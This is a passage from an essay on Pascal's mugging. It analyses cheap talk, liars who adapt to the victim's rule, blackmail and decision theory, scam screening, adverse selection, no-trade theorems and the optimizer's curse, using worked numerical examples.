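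The harm might also come from somebody else. Perhaps the man in the alley is an ordinary fraud, and an unseen onlooker will kill if Pascal pays the man. Evidence of fraud doesn't make this onlooker less likely, but nor does it make less likely a different onlooker who will kill if Pascal refuses. If the two are equally likely, they cancel, and the small chance that the man himself is honest determines whether Pascal should pay.

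The proponent compares the argument to the principle that failing to find expected evidence for a theory counts against that theory. This principle can justify lowering the credence that refusing causes the harm, but it doesn't show whether that credence falls below another credence, which may be falling at the same rate.

### Muggings without a mugger

How much the Mugger's words matter also depends on what Pascal believed before he heard them. In the comments on *Alternate approaches to Pascal’s Mugging*, one reader doubted that a few familiar statements that are easy to make could change anyone's probabilities significantly. Another answered that with 3^^^3 units of utility at stake, even a shift of one in a googolplex would be enough to change the decision. The first reader replied that this would be true only if the probabilities already balanced to within one in a googolplex.

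This is a good reply. Suppose that *b* exceeds *a* by 10^-14 before the Mugger speaks, and that his promise shifts the difference by 10^-16 in his favour. Pascal should still refuse, however large *N* is, because *N* multiplies both the original difference and the shift. The promise can settle the choice only if *a* and *b* were almost exactly equal beforehand. If they weren't, what Pascal should do with his wallet already depended on some remote possibility before the Mugger made his offer.

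A reader called Kindly, commenting on Pentashagon's post, described what they called the scariest version of the mugging. Even before Kindly wrote anything, you could have hypothesized that Kindly would give 3^^^3 people candy instead of torturing them if you sent Kindly five dollars. Under countless similar hypotheses, some odd action would lead to a ridiculously good outcome. Most are very improbable, but nobody has shown that they are all improbable enough to ignore.

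Yudkowsky agreed that this was "the real core" of the problem and said he was somewhat surprised that Bostrom had left it out. The problem arises even if nobody asks for money, because a hypothesis can describe vastly more people without becoming much more complicated. Another reader noted that this "rules out game-theoretic solutions."

Pascal can lower his credence in a promise because frauds make it more often than honest people do. When a thought merely occurs to him, nobody has made a promise, so he has no one to suspect of lying. Someone discussing *Alternate approaches to Pascal’s Mugging* gave the example of a god who tortures people for eternity if they steal from the cookie jar. Religious belief is weak evidence for some such god, so an agent might feel obliged to destroy every cookie jar. The commenter thought that the original story triggers our instincts against being cheated,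 but that the problem remains when nobody is trying to cheat us.

Charity raises the same difficulty. A donor who buys bed nets might save a child who grows up to find a way into other dimensions and rescue 10^10^10^10 people there. That seems at least as likely as saving them by paying the mugger, which is a fair reason not to pay him. But the nets might instead save someone who goes on to kill that many people. As the donor considers stranger possibilities, the expected value of the donation can keep swinging between enormously good and enormously bad without converging.

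Hiller and Hasan's pairing argument applies here, and it is more plausible than it was in the alley, because nobody has said anything to favour one side. They say that a reader is just as likely to get days of bliss from going about ordinary business as from handing a wallet to the next person they meet. Their case against Balfour's mugger, who appeals to the long-term future, likewise holds only where the remote risks on each side are equal. But exact equality is no easier to establish when nobody speaks, and it no longer holds for an agent who notices even slight evidence about cookie jars.

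The commenter who suggested the evil tempter imagined that the next rock you see might be a superpowerful alien with inscrutable demands. If the Mugger can exploit you, he concluded, you have "already been mugged by your own decision theory." He proposed that a decision theory should guarantee a ceiling on probability times utility for every possible event, given what the agent knows at the time. A later reader of the post pointed out that the ceiling might be too high. If it were worth 20 happy years, a mugger could still take almost everything Pascal had. The first commenter then suggested a stronger rule, that probability times utility should shrink to zero as utility grows without limit. Either rule would constrain Pascal's beliefs about rocks as much as his beliefs about muggers, so he would need a reason other than distrust of strangers to adopt it.

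## Muggers who fit the offer to the victim's rule

Unlike a rock, a mugger might behave differently when Pascal changes his rule for dealing with muggers. If Pascal notices that liars tend to promise round numbers and starts trusting people who promise exactly 1,697 happy days, the next liar will promise 1,697.

### Who names the last number

In the first of Baumann's three games, you name a number, your opponent names another, and he wins if his is higher. The second, described earlier, is equivalent, because *m* × 1/*n* is greater than 1 exactly when his *m* is larger than your *n*. In the third, which Baumann calls "Looks Like A Tricky Game", you can keep some thing *t* or hand it over for a probability *p* of getting something with utility *m*. It is no trickier than the others if you have to state *p* before your opponent names *m*. Bostrom's Pascal gives a probability of one in 10 quadrillion,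 which amounts to naming 10^16, and the Mugger answers with 10^18.

Hearing the promise before stating a credence makes Pascal the second player only if the Mugger can't predict that credence. Suppose Pascal's credence in a promise of *N* Utils is 1/(1,000 × √N), and the Mugger knows it. Pascal will hand over a wallet worth 1 Util for any promise above a million Utils, so the Mugger promises two million. Pascal spoke last, but he had settled on his rule before the Mugger chose a number, so the Mugger could choose one that the rule would accept.

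A commenter on *Pascal's Mugging as an epistemic problem* reverses the roles with "Pascal's Reformed Mugger", who will give you, once only, any amount of utility you ask for. He wants nothing in return, so he has no wallet to gain by lying. But if the amount multiplied by your chance of getting it grows without limit, you have no best request, because some larger one is always better. Moving second can protect Pascal from a liar's choice of number, but not from credences that fall too slowly as the amount grows.

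### Claims that cost nothing

Economists call a message cheap talk if the sender loses nothing by sending it and the receiver can't check it before acting. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) gives the standard model. A sender sends a message to a less informed receiver, who then does something that affects them both. In equilibrium, when neither can gain by changing only his own strategy, the sender in effect reveals only which of several ranges the truth falls in.

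Wolitzky (2024) gives a small example in *Lecture 4* of a course at MIT. The truth is 0, 1/4, 1/2 or 3/4. The receiver wants to choose an action equal to the truth, while the sender wants the action to be 3/16 above it. If the receiver believed exact reports, a sender who saw 0 would report 1/4, because 1/4 is only 1/16 away from the action he wants, while 0 is 3/16 away. So the receiver can't rely on exact reports, but he may be able to rely on a vaguer one, such as "the lower half", depending on how likely the four values are. The sender can credibly say more when the two people's interests are closer.

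The mugger wants the wallet whatever the truth is, so his interests are about as far from Pascal's as they could be. Wolitzky notes that when a sender always prefers the same one of two actions, every equilibrium is uninformative. If "I am an Operator of the Seventh Dimension" got more wallets than "I am hungry", everyone who wanted a wallet would claim to be an Operator, and the claim would no longer help Pascal tell real Operators from impostors. In the extreme case, a "babbling equilibrium", the messages are unrelated to the truth and the receiver acts on his prior beliefs.

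Free talk can be informative when the speaker has no stake in the particular point. In another of Wolitzky's examples, a seller has two goods and the buyer will take at most one. The seller earns the same from either, so he has no reason to lie about which is better, and telling the buyer raises the chance of a sale from 1/2 to 2/3. The Mugger could be just as believable about which of two rewards Pascal would enjoy more, but that wouldn't show that he has any rewards at all.

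*Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* describes a continuum from cheap talk to communication in which people can withhold information but can't lie about it. The deposit of 12 livres would put the Mugger somewhere in between, because it makes lying expensive without letting Pascal check the Mugger's claims about the Seventh Dimension.

### A game with liars who adapt

Honest offerers complicate this because they announce what they will deliver instead of picking whatever number sounds best. Their numbers are informative until the liars adjust their own offers in response. The small game worked out here shows how far that adjustment can go.

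As before, a share *h* of the strangers are honest, and a share *q(N)* of these announce *N*. The rest are liars who know Pascal's rule, and a share *r(N)* of them announce *N*. Pascal pays if *N* times the chance of honesty is at least *w*. Paying everyone who says *N* gains him *h* × *q(N)* × (*N* − *w*) from the honest ones and costs him (1 − *h*) × *r(N)* × *w* in wallets handed to liars. He is indifferent when the two are equal, which happens when

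*r(N) = h × q(N) × (N − w) / [(1 − h) × w]*

He should pay if fewer liars than this say *N*, and refuse if more do. Liars make whatever offers he is paying for, and more keep arriving until he stops, although they don't intend to spoil each other's trade.

They can spoil every number at once if these shares add up to no more than 1. Adding them up over every *N* above *w* gives the condition

*h × (mean excess) ≤ w × (1 − h)*

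where the mean excess is the average of max(*N* − *w*, 0) over the honest offerers. (A promise worth less than the wallet counts as zero, since Pascal would refuse it anyway.)

Suppose the wallet is worth 1 Util, one offerer in a billion is honest, and the mean excess is a million. The left side is then 10^-9 × 10^6, or one in 1,000, and the right side is almost 1. One liar per 1,000 offerers would be enough to make every number worth refusing, so Pascal should refuse everything. No other outcome is stable, because if he paid for some number, all the liars would switch to it, and they are at least a thousand times as many as are needed to make it worth refusing.

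If the mean excess rises to 10 billion, the left side is 10, so there are too few liars, and Pascal should pay for every number above 1 that honest people announce. Nearly all his wallets go to liars, but he still gains 9 Utils per offer on average.

Against these adaptable liars, Pascal either pays for every promise worth more than his wallet or pays for none, so he could decide before the stranger names a number. In the earlier model, a promise of 10^8 looked credible because frauds rarely made huge promises. Adaptable liars would notice this and make more of them, so the promise would lose that credibility.

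Muggers can't spoil every offer if the mean excess is infinite. Dividing the condition by *h* and *w* shows that spoiling every offer takes at least as many liars per honest offerer as the mean excess divided by *w*. The first example required a million and had a billion available. When *q(N)* falls as N^-2, no finite number of liars is enough. A billion liars per honest offerer could spoil every promise up to a number about 700 million digits long, but 3^^^^3 is far larger. In practice the liars would spread their offers over larger numbers instead, and Pascal would keep paying them.

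### Liars who come because Pascal pays

The game takes *h* as given, but a liar also decides whether to approach Pascal. Suppose the wallet is worth *w* to him too, and the time and risk of an approach amount to a loss of *k*. He approaches if the chance that Pascal accepts, multiplied by *w*, is greater than *k*.

Suppose that the mean excess is a million, the wallet is worth 1 Util, and there are only 1,000 liars for each honest offerer. Pascal pays everybody because he gains nearly 1,000 Utils per offer on average. If a liar gives up 0.05 Utils to make an approach, he gains a net 0.95. Pascal's reputation for paying therefore attracts more liars, until there are a million for each honest offerer. Paying then gains Pascal nothing on average, so he is indifferent between paying and refusing. The number of liars stops changing when he pays one stranger in twenty, because a liar then expects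 to receive 0.05 Utils, exactly what he gave up to make the approach.

Two commenters on *Pascal's Mugging as an epistemic problem* worried about this. One warned that if you give this mugger ten dollars, anyone can take ten more with the same argument, as often as they like. The other said that at odds of one in 10 quadrillion, charlatans would take all your money long before you met an honest mugger, leaving you nothing to offer him. This second comment shows a real gap in the calculation of 99 Utils, which leaves out the value of keeping your wallet for a better offer later.

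Pascal's reputation doesn't affect how often he gets false offers from the joker or the deluded man, because they aren't after his wallet.

Leaving them aside, Pascal can do much better than break even. Suppose he accepts 4% of offers at random and everybody knows it. A liar then loses 0.05 Utils by making an offer and expects to get only 0.04 back, so he doesn't make one. If the honest offerers still come, Pascal gains on average 4% of a million, or 40,000 Utils, for each one he meets.

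### Choosing a rule before the offer arrives

Once the liars are gone, every stranger who makes Pascal an offer is honest, so if he updates on the offer in front of him, he should accept it. But his rule tells him to refuse 96 times in 100. If he accepts whenever he can see that the offer is good, he will accept every offer again, and the liars will return.

Updating on an offer and choosing a rule in advance can recommend different acts only if the rule affects which offers arrive or what they contain. The two methods agree about a sealed lottery ticket or a deluded stranger, because the best rule is to accept whatever will look worth accepting at the time. They differ when the other person decides what to do by predicting what Pascal will do.

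Blackmail is the usual example. In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015), a blackmailer predicts whether an agent would pay, and blackmails the agent only if he expects to be paid. An agent that never pays is better off than one that always does, because it receives no threats. But causal decision theory, which judges an act by what it will cause, recommends paying once the blackmailer has released a virus, since refusing can't undo the release. "Updateless" theories instead pick the best policy without regard to what the agent has observed, and then follow it.

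In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) ask the agent to consider what would happen if her decision procedure gave a different answer, including in the minds of people who predict it. Their main example is Newcomb's problem. One box visibly contains $1,000. A closed box contains $1,000,000 if a predictor who is right 99% of the time expected the agent to take only that box, and is empty otherwise. A causal decision theorist takes both boxes, since the money is already there or not, and typically leaves with $1,000. An agent who follows Yudkowsky and Soares takes only the closed box and expects $990,000. They compare her and the predictor to two calculators on opposite sides of the globe, which give the same answer to a sum without any signal passing between them.

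Yudkowsky and Soares say that such agents resist blackmail without having to bind themselves beforehand. Others think the protection comes entirely from the binding. In a blog post, Pruss (2015) points out that an agent who adopts a policy of refusing could drop it later, and would be better off doing so once the blackmail has arrived, which makes him a target again. Pruss considers a model in which making a commitment changes the agent's utility function. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz says that a future self who is bound makes no decision and just carries out the plan. One could then say that Pascal should want to be bound to refuse, but should accept if he isn't.

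Much of this dispute disappears if Pascal expects to meet muggers for the rest of his life, because accepting today then *causes* more liars to come tomorrow. Under the 4% rule, accepting an offer he was supposed to refuse gains him a million Utils on average. If accepting ruins his reputation, he loses 40,000 Utils for each later honest offer, so he should stick to the rule if he expects more than 25 of them. A causal decision theorist can act on this reason. But it no longer holds when someone promises 10^18 Utils, since one such offer, if honest, is worth more than everything he could lose on later offers.

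Nor does choosing in advance help if the mean of *q* is infinite, because accepting even 4% of offers then has infinite expected value.

### Why a threat is different from a promise

*Pascal's Mugging as an epistemic problem* suggests that Yudkowsky's version "disappears" if you commit to ignoring blackmail and accepting only trades that benefit both sides, but that this doesn't work for Bostrom's promise. It makes sense to separate the two versions, because a rule of never paying drives away any honest people who came for the money as well as the liars. Pascal is better off without honest people who threaten to kill someone, but he loses something if they were offering quadrillions of happy days. *Factors of extortion scenarios* makes a similar contrast: giving in encourages other people to extort you, whereas a successful bargain makes others more likely to trade with you.

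How well the rule works depends on what the threatener wants. Shavell and Spier (2002), in *Threats Without Binding Commitment*, study a threatener who can't commit to carrying out the threat if the victim refuses or to holding back if the victim pays. If carrying out the threat would hurt him, he can't extract any money, because he would have no reason to act after a refusal. If he would benefit from carrying it out, his success depends on whether he can repeat the threat after taking the money. Pascal therefore gains little by paying a mugger who can come back with the same demand.

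The mugger's reputation matters too. *Factors of extortion scenarios* mentions that mafia members may gain respect by carrying out threats, though it expects such effects to usually be bad for the threatener. A mugger with other victims to impress might therefore go to more trouble than Pascal's five dollars alone would justify.

A policy of refusing removes the motive of anyone who makes threats only to get paid. It has no effect on a being who will kill the 3^^^^3 people whether or not Pascal pays, but paying has no effect either. The difficult case is a being who wants to kill them for his own reasons but would give this up for five dollars. His threat doesn't depend on expecting Pascal to give in, so he makes it whatever Pascal's policy is, and he kills them if Pascal refuses.

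Let the harm be *D* Utils and the payment demanded be *w*. Suppose a Pascal who always pays can expect one threat, so he loses *w*. A Pascal who never pays faces a genuine threat only with some small probability *e*, from somebody who misjudged him or wanted to do the harm anyway, so he loses *e* × *D* on average. Refusing is the better policy if *e* is less than *w*/*D*. If the harm is 1,000 Utils and the payment is 1 Util, *e* must be below one in 1,000, which a firm reputation for refusing might well achieve. If the harm is 10^18 Utils, *e* must be below one in 10^18.

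"Disappears" is therefore much too strong. A commitment to refuse works very well against ordinary blackmail, but Yudkowsky's mugger can beat it by naming a larger number, just as he beat a fixed discount for asking. Pascal would need to be sure that almost nobody makes such threats for their own sake, and to become surer as the threats grow.

### Pitches that put most people off

The liars discussed so far all wanted their listeners to believe them. *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?* (Herley, 2012) explains why a scammer may prefer that most people don't. On a website that catalogs scam emails, 51% mention Nigeria as the source of the money and another 34% mention some other West African country. This seems like a mistake, because many people associate Nigeria with exactly this kind of fraud. The scammers could surely name a different country, since they already invent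 stolen millions, wicked in-laws and secret deposit boxes.

In Herley's model, a swindler gains a net *G* from pursuing a "viable" target, meaning someone who will send money, and loses *C* from pursuing anyone else. If he can't tell them apart, pursuing everybody is profitable only when the viable share is greater than *C*/(*G* + *C*). If 1% of people are viable, *G* has to be more than 99 times *C*. For this fraud, Herley guesses that perhaps one person in 10,000 is viable, or even fewer.

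Sending the first email costs almost nothing. The expense begins when people reply, since the swindler then has to write to each of them, and sometimes telephone, and the ones who play along for a while before backing out are a dead loss. He can't observe who is gullible, so he writes an email that hardly anyone else will answer. Here are some invented figures, with *G* at $2,000 and *C* at $20:

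| Email | Replies | People who pay | Gain from them | Cost of the other replies | Profit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plausible | 10,000 | 50 | $100,000 | $199,000 | −$99,000 |
| Outlandish | 500 | 30 | $60,000 | $9,400 | $50,600 |

The plausible email reaches more victims but still loses money, because it also attracts thousands of people who eventually see through the story.

This also suggests wasting the mugger's time as a defense. Some people reply to scammers for this purpose, and Herley shows that it could do disproportionate damage, since a tenfold drop in the share of viable targets can cut the number of victims a thousandfold. In the entry model, time-wasters raise *k*. Pascal could do the same by questioning the Mugger at length and then leaving without paying.

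Herley's explanation is plausible, but he only has counts of the emails sent and no data on which ones succeed. Cognition and Culture's *Why do scammers persist in saying they are from Nigeria?* makes this criticism and suggests that the web may be full of beginners copying an easy format that used to work. The dispute hardly matters for Pascal, because outlandish pitches would come largely from swindlers either way.

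Pascal shouldn't reason that no serious swindler would open with magical powers and 1,000 quadrillion happy days, so the man must be mad or telling the truth. If Herley is right, a swindler might choose that opening because it is absurd. Nearly everyone who hears it walks away, and the few who stay include anyone who follows Pascal's rule and multiplies the ridiculous promise by a small probability.

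An honest Operator, by contrast, loses nothing if sceptics take his offer seriously, so he has reason to sound believable or to bring some proof. If one liar in 100 opened with an absurd promise in order to put off sceptics, and only one honest offerer in 10,000 did so, the absurdity would have a likelihood ratio of 1/100 for honesty against lying.

Screening explains mass mailings better than it explains Bostrom's mugging, though. His Mugger already knows how Pascal makes decisions, so he doesn't need the offer to screen victims, and he takes the wallet on the spot, without a long correspondence. Screening also gives liars little reason to prefer 3^^^^3 to 10^18. Once a promise is absurd enough to drive the sceptics away, making it larger won't drive away many more. So Herley's argument can justify one large cut in Pascal's credence when the promise becomes ridiculous, but not further cuts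 as the promise grows.

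## Bets and probabilities chosen by someone who knows more

The liars discussed so far make promises they won't keep. A stranger can also take Pascal's money with a bet he intends to honour, if he knows something Pascal doesn't.

Suppose the stranger has tossed a fair coin and is hiding it under his hand. He offers 2 to 1 on heads, so Pascal wins 2 livres if the coin shows heads and loses 1 if it shows tails. If heads and tails are equally likely, the bet is worth half a livre to Pascal on average. But there is a probability *L* that the stranger has peeked, in which case he offers the bet only if he saw tails. If he hasn't peeked, he offers it whatever the coin shows.

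If the coin shows heads, Pascal gets the offer with probability 1 − *L*. If it shows tails, he is certain to get it. Heads and tails were equally likely to begin with, so

*chance of heads given the offer = (1 − L) / (2 − L)*

If half of 100 such strangers peek, the 50 who don't peek all offer the bet, and 25 of their coins show heads. Of the 50 who peek, 25 see tails and offer the bet, and the other 25 see heads and walk away. Pascal gets 75 offers and would win 25 of them. One win in three is the break-even rate at 2 to 1, so he should refuse when *L* is above 1/2. At *k* to 1, the bet is worth taking only if *k* × (1 − *L*) is greater than 1, so at 10 to 1 *L* must be below 0.9.

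The general rule is to value a bet given that someone offered it, not as if it had come up at random. Even though the coin is fair, the tosses on which Pascal gets an offer are a biased sample.

The limit rises with the odds, but *L* can rise with them too, so better odds don't always make a bet worth taking. Someone who offers 10 to 1 on a fair coin without peeking loses 4.50 livres on average for every livre Pascal stakes, so few people want to make that offer. Someone who has seen tails can offer any odds without risk. If 40% of the strangers who set out to offer 2 to 1 have peeked, and 95% of those who set out to offer 10 to 1, Pascal should take the bet at 2 to 1 and refuse the one at 10 to 1. For a bet at *k* to 1 to be worth taking, the share who haven't peeked must stay above 1/*k*. Similarly, if Pascal is to keep refusing larger and larger promises, his credence in them must fall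 at least in proportion to their size.

### Used cars, grain and a dealer's prices

Economists call this problem adverse selection. The deals you are offered tend to be worse than average because the other side chose to offer them. The classic example is from Akerlof's *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970). Suppose, much as he does, that used cars are worth anything from $0 to $2,000 to their owners, with every value equally common, and that each car is worth 50% more to a buyer. Owners know what their own cars are worth, but buyers can't tell one car from another.

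Every car is worth more to a buyer than to its owner, so every sale could benefit both. But at a price of $1,000, only people whose cars are worth less than $1,000 to them will sell. The average car on offer is then worth $500 to its owner and $750 to a buyer, which is less than the price. At $600, the average car on offer is worth $450 to a buyer. At every price, the average car on offer is worth less to a buyer than the price, so nobody buys a car.

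The market in Akerlof's example collapses only if buyers can't inspect the cars and sellers can't vouch for them. A guarantee could restore the trade for the same reason that the deposit of 12 livres helped Pascal. The example also suggests that Pascal should worry about how little the Mugger wants. A seller of 1,000 quadrillion happy days could surely get more than 10 livres for them, unless they cost him almost nothing to supply.

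Milgrom and Stokey (1982), in *Information, trade and common knowledge*, ask whether a grain trader who gets a private report on the crop should use it to speculate. They prove that he can't expect to gain by it under these assumptions:

- Before the private information arrived, no further trade could have made anyone better off without making someone else worse off.
- The traders agree on how likely each piece of information would be in each possible state of the crop, though they may disagree about how likely those states are.
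- None of them enjoys risk for its own sake.
- It is common knowledge that everyone finds the proposed trade acceptable. Each trader knows it, knows that the others know it, and so on.

The only reason left to trade is the hope of winning a bet, and at least one trader should take the others' willingness to bet as bad news. A footnote credits Milton Harris with naming this the Groucho Marx Theorem, after the comedian's remark that he would never join a club that would have him as a member.

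Their example has two traders, here called Ann and Bob, and an even-money bet on some event. Ann wins a dollar if it happens, and Bob wins a dollar if it doesn't. There are five possible signals, with these joint probabilities:

| Signal | Event happens | Event doesn't happen |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 4 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| 5 | 0.05 | 0.20 |

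Ann can't tell signal 1 from 2, or 3 from 4. Bob can't tell 2 from 3, or 4 from 5.

Suppose Ann learns that the signal is 1 or 2. Her chance of winning is 0.25/0.45, or 5/9, so the bet looks good. But Bob recognizes signal 1 and would refuse to bet on it, because the event then has an 80% chance of happening. If he accepts, the signal must be 2, and Ann's chance of winning drops to 0.05/0.20, or 1/4, so she should refuse. By the same reasoning, Bob should refuse if he learns that the signal is 4 or 5.

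Now suppose the signal is 3. Ann knows only that it is 3 or 4, and Bob knows only that it is 2 or 3, so each starts out with a 2/3 chance of winning. Ann learns nothing by asking whether Bob's information alone would make him want to bet, because it would in either case. But she can reason that Bob refuses when he learns that the signal is 4 or 5, so if he is willing to bet, the signal must be 3, and the event is as likely to happen as not. Anyone even slightly averse to risk would then refuse.

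Real traders may not reason this far. *More on Arrow's Explanatory Gap and the Milgrom-Stokey Argument* (2021) objects that the theorem assumes every agent can calculate the equilibrium price, which leaves no room for a theory of how prices form. In the example, Ann and Bob bet on signal 3 if they reason naively or carry the reasoning only one step. The theorem is better read as a warning about what an opponent's willingness to bet implies than as a prediction that people won't bet.

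A dealer who must quote prices can't refuse to trade with customers who may know more than he does, so his prices have to reflect what a customer's wish to buy or sell suggests about the share's value. Glosten and Milgrom (1985) work out how in *Bid, Ask and Transaction Prices in a Specialist Market*. Suppose a share will turn out to be worth either $0 or $100, with equal probability. One customer in five knows which, and the rest are equally likely to buy or sell. The next customer buys with probability 0.6 if the share is worth $100 and 0.4 if it is worth $0. The share is therefore worth $60 on average when a customer wants to buy and $40 when a customer wants to sell, so a dealer who sells at $60 and buys at $40 expects to break even.

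A market maker sets his higher price, the one at which he sells, before he knows whether the next customer will buy, but he bases it on what he would learn from a purchase. Pascal could have done the same in Bostrom's dialogue. When the Mugger asked how likely he was to keep his promise, Pascal could have listed a separate credence for each amount the Mugger might promise.

*Dynamic Adverse Selection and Liquidity* (2022) quotes an older account in which a dealer must gain more from customers who need to trade than he loses to better-informed customers. In Glosten and Milgrom's model, competition reduces his profit to zero, so his gains equal his losses. The dealer is risk-neutral, trades one unit at a time, and knows how often informed customers arrive. If there are too many of them, and poor prices drive the other customers away, he may be unable to break even at any price. Trading then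 stops and can't restart until the informed customers leave or their information gets out some other way.

The size of an order can matter as well. In Easley and O'Hara's *Price, Trade Size, and Information in Securities Markets* (1987), order size affects prices because it changes what people think the asset is worth. A customer with inside information has reason to trade a lot, so a large order is worse news for the dealer than a small one.

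### Bets as a measure of credence

These results create a problem for a well-known definition of credence. In the 1930s, the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti defined a person's probability for an event as the single price at which he must be ready to either buy or sell a ticket that pays 1 if the event happens. If he names 0.6 when he thinks the event has an even chance, an opponent can charge him 0.6 for a ticket he values at 0.5.

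That gives him a reason to be honest if the opponent knows no more than he does. Glosten and Milgrom's dealer has a credence of exactly 1/2 that the share will pay, but he won't buy or sell at $50 because he would expect to lose money to informed customers. Each of his prices reflects what he would believe after a particular kind of order, so anyone who read his credence off those prices would wrongly conclude that it was 0.4, 0.6, or a vague range between them.

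Ann refuses an even-money bet with Bob on an event to which she gives a 5/9 chance. Her refusal shows only that she would think the event unlikely if Bob were willing to bet, not that she thinks it unlikely now.

De Finetti's definition could be limited to opponents who are known to be ignorant, but this makes it partly circular, since an opponent's ignorance is itself something a person has credences about. A choice without an opponent works better. *What is so wrong with the dogmatic solution to recklessness* gives a version based on the statistician Leonard Savage's theory, in which you think A is more likely than B if you would choose a prize that depends on A over the same prize depending on B. Nobody takes the other side, so nobody's willingness can reveal anything. (The person making the choice may still suspect that whoever arranged it has rigged it, a familiar worry about Ellsberg's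 experiment.)

Pascal's refusal to pay doesn't settle what he thinks of the Mugger's powers. At most, it shows that after a man in an alley has asked him for money, he thinks paying is hardly more likely to get him the reward than refusing. His credence that beings with such powers exist could be much higher.

### A coin that the mugger can turn over

In the coin bet, Pascal trusts the stranger to pay but worries about what the stranger has seen. With the Mugger, Pascal worries about payment instead, because there is no hidden coin and the outcome depends entirely on what the Mugger does.

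One formula covers both doubts. Let *d* be the chance that the stranger pays when Pascal wins. The coin bet is worth taking only if *k* × *d* × (1 − *L*) is greater than 1. At a racecourse or stock exchange, *d* is close to 1, but in the alley it is the main problem. It may also fall as *k* rises, since a man who can pay 2 livres may not be able to pay 2,000.

A stranger who peeks sees heads half the time and walks away, so some of the informed people Pascal meets never make him an offer. A liar can make one every time. The stranger also can't change the coin after Pascal bets, whereas the Mugger can decide whether to keep his word after he has the wallet, and may not yet know what he will do when he makes the offer.

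The biggest difference between the bet and the mugging is what a generous offer costs the person making it. An uninformed bettor who offers 10 to 1 instead of 2 to 1 loses more money when he is wrong, so generous odds suggest that the bettor knows the result. This gives Pascal a reason to expect *L* to rise with *k*. That reason doesn't directly apply to the mugging, because a mugger who never pays can promise a larger sum at no extra cost.

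The rule of valuing an offer given that someone made it also applies to the mugging, since it is just Bayes' rule. The no-trade theorem mostly doesn't apply, because it assumes that the parties have no reason to trade except to bet against each other. Bostrom's Mugger claims that both sides would gain, as when a baker sells bread. If that claim is false, Pascal has a good reason to refuse, but the reason is the mugger's lie rather than the theorem.

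Glosten and Milgrom's model is more useful. Honest offerers correspond to customers who need to trade, and liars to insiders. Pascal can afford to pay everyone only if his gains from the honest offerers cover his losses to the liars, the same condition that decided whether he should pay muggers who adapt to his rule. But the model requires the share's value to have a finite variance, and if honest promises follow the N^-2 pattern, they don't even have a finite mean. Unlike Pascal, the dealer also knows how often insiders arrive.

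### Estimates that somebody picked

Bostrom's Mugger lets Pascal supply the probability, but many people who want money bring their own estimates of how much good it will do. These estimates can mislead even when each one is honest.

Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, imagine three options that are all worth exactly zero. Someone estimates each one separately, with normally distributed errors that have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If he chooses the option with the highest estimate, he will be disappointed by 0.85 on average. The average disappointment rises to about 1.5 with ten options and about 2.5 with a hundred. His mistake is to take the highest estimate at face value, since an estimate is more likely to be the highest if its error is positive.

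When the options really differ in value, the disappointment is smaller, because the best one depends less on a lucky error to rank first. (Smith and Winkler corrected some of their figures for this case in 2007, after finding a mistake in their simulation, but the pattern is the same.) Professionals make this mistake too. Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026) looked at 55 papers on data-driven decision-making published in *Management Science* over a decade. All but two judged a policy's benefits by a method prone to the winner's curse. This is a close relative of the optimizer's curse, in which the highest bidder at an auction tends to be the one who overestimated the prize most.

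Smith and Winkler's remedy is to adjust each estimate with Bayes' rule before comparing them, which they describe as "disciplined skepticism". Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, proposed much the same for charities in its *Why we can't take expected value estimates literally (even when they're unbiased)* (2011). Coverage Critic's *The optimizer's curse & wrong-way reductions* (2019) connects the two proposals, though Karnofsky doesn't mention the curse directly.

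He starts with beer. The review site BeerAdvocate in effect gave every beer ten extra reviews at the site's average of 3.66 stars. A beer with one real review of five stars therefore scored 3.78, while a beer with a hundred of them scored 4.88. A charity's estimate doesn't come with a number of reviews, so Karnofsky treats it as a measurement with a known spread of errors. Suppose that the value of the actions open to you follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and that an estimate of *X* has an error with standard deviation *s*. Bayes' rule then averages the two, weighting each by one over its variance:

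*adjusted value = (0 × 1 + X × 1/s²) / (1 + 1/s²) = X / (1 + s²)*

Everything depends on how *s* changes as the claim gets bigger:

| Estimate X | Adjusted, if s = 1 | Adjusted, if s = √X | Adjusted, if s = X |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 5 | 0.91 | 0.099 |
| 1,000 | 500 | 0.999 | 0.001 |
| 1,000,000 | 500,000 | just under 1 | a millionth |

Karnofsky thinks the last column fits Pascal's mugging, because the estimate is so rough that the truth could easily be 0 or 2*X*. Beyond *X* = 1, a larger claim counts for less. He contrasts this with someone who feels cautious because he allows a 99.99% chance that an estimate is worthless. If the estimate is a million, its expected value is still 100. He makes the same mistake as someone who applies a fixed discount to the Mugger's offer and then lets the Mugger choose its size.

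Karnofsky also worries that if donors took estimates literally and gave to whichever charity had the highest one, however poor the evidence for it, charities would have every incentive to announce a focus on promising programs and withhold anything that might lower their estimates.

### What the adjustment assumes

The last column depends on the bell curve's very thin tails. *Bayesian Adjustment Does Not Defeat Existential Risk Charity* points out that Karnofsky's method discards enormous claims because the prior already gave them almost no probability.

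The same critique has a simple example of the method's appeal and its problem. A charity wants to invent metawidgets, which have a 49.99% chance of being worth 0, a 50% chance of being worth 1, and a 0.01% chance of being worth 100, so their expected value is 0.51. An analysis that is right half the time, and otherwise picks one of the three values at random, gives an answer of 100. This answer is four times as likely if the true value is 100 as if it isn't, yet the expected value rises only to 0.54, which seems quite right. But if the top value were a million, and just as likely, the same analysis would raise the expected value to about 400. The adjustment limits the effect of large claims only if the prior makes large values rare enough.

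With a bell curve as the prior, the adjusted value sinks towards zero as the claim grows. If the prior density instead falls as 1/x² for large values in both directions, with *s* still equal to *X*, the adjusted value levels off. The limit is about 1.5 when the density is proportional to 1/(1 + |x|)². If the density falls only as 1/x^1.5, the adjusted value grows without limit, roughly as √X, and the Mugger can again get the wallet by naming a big enough number.

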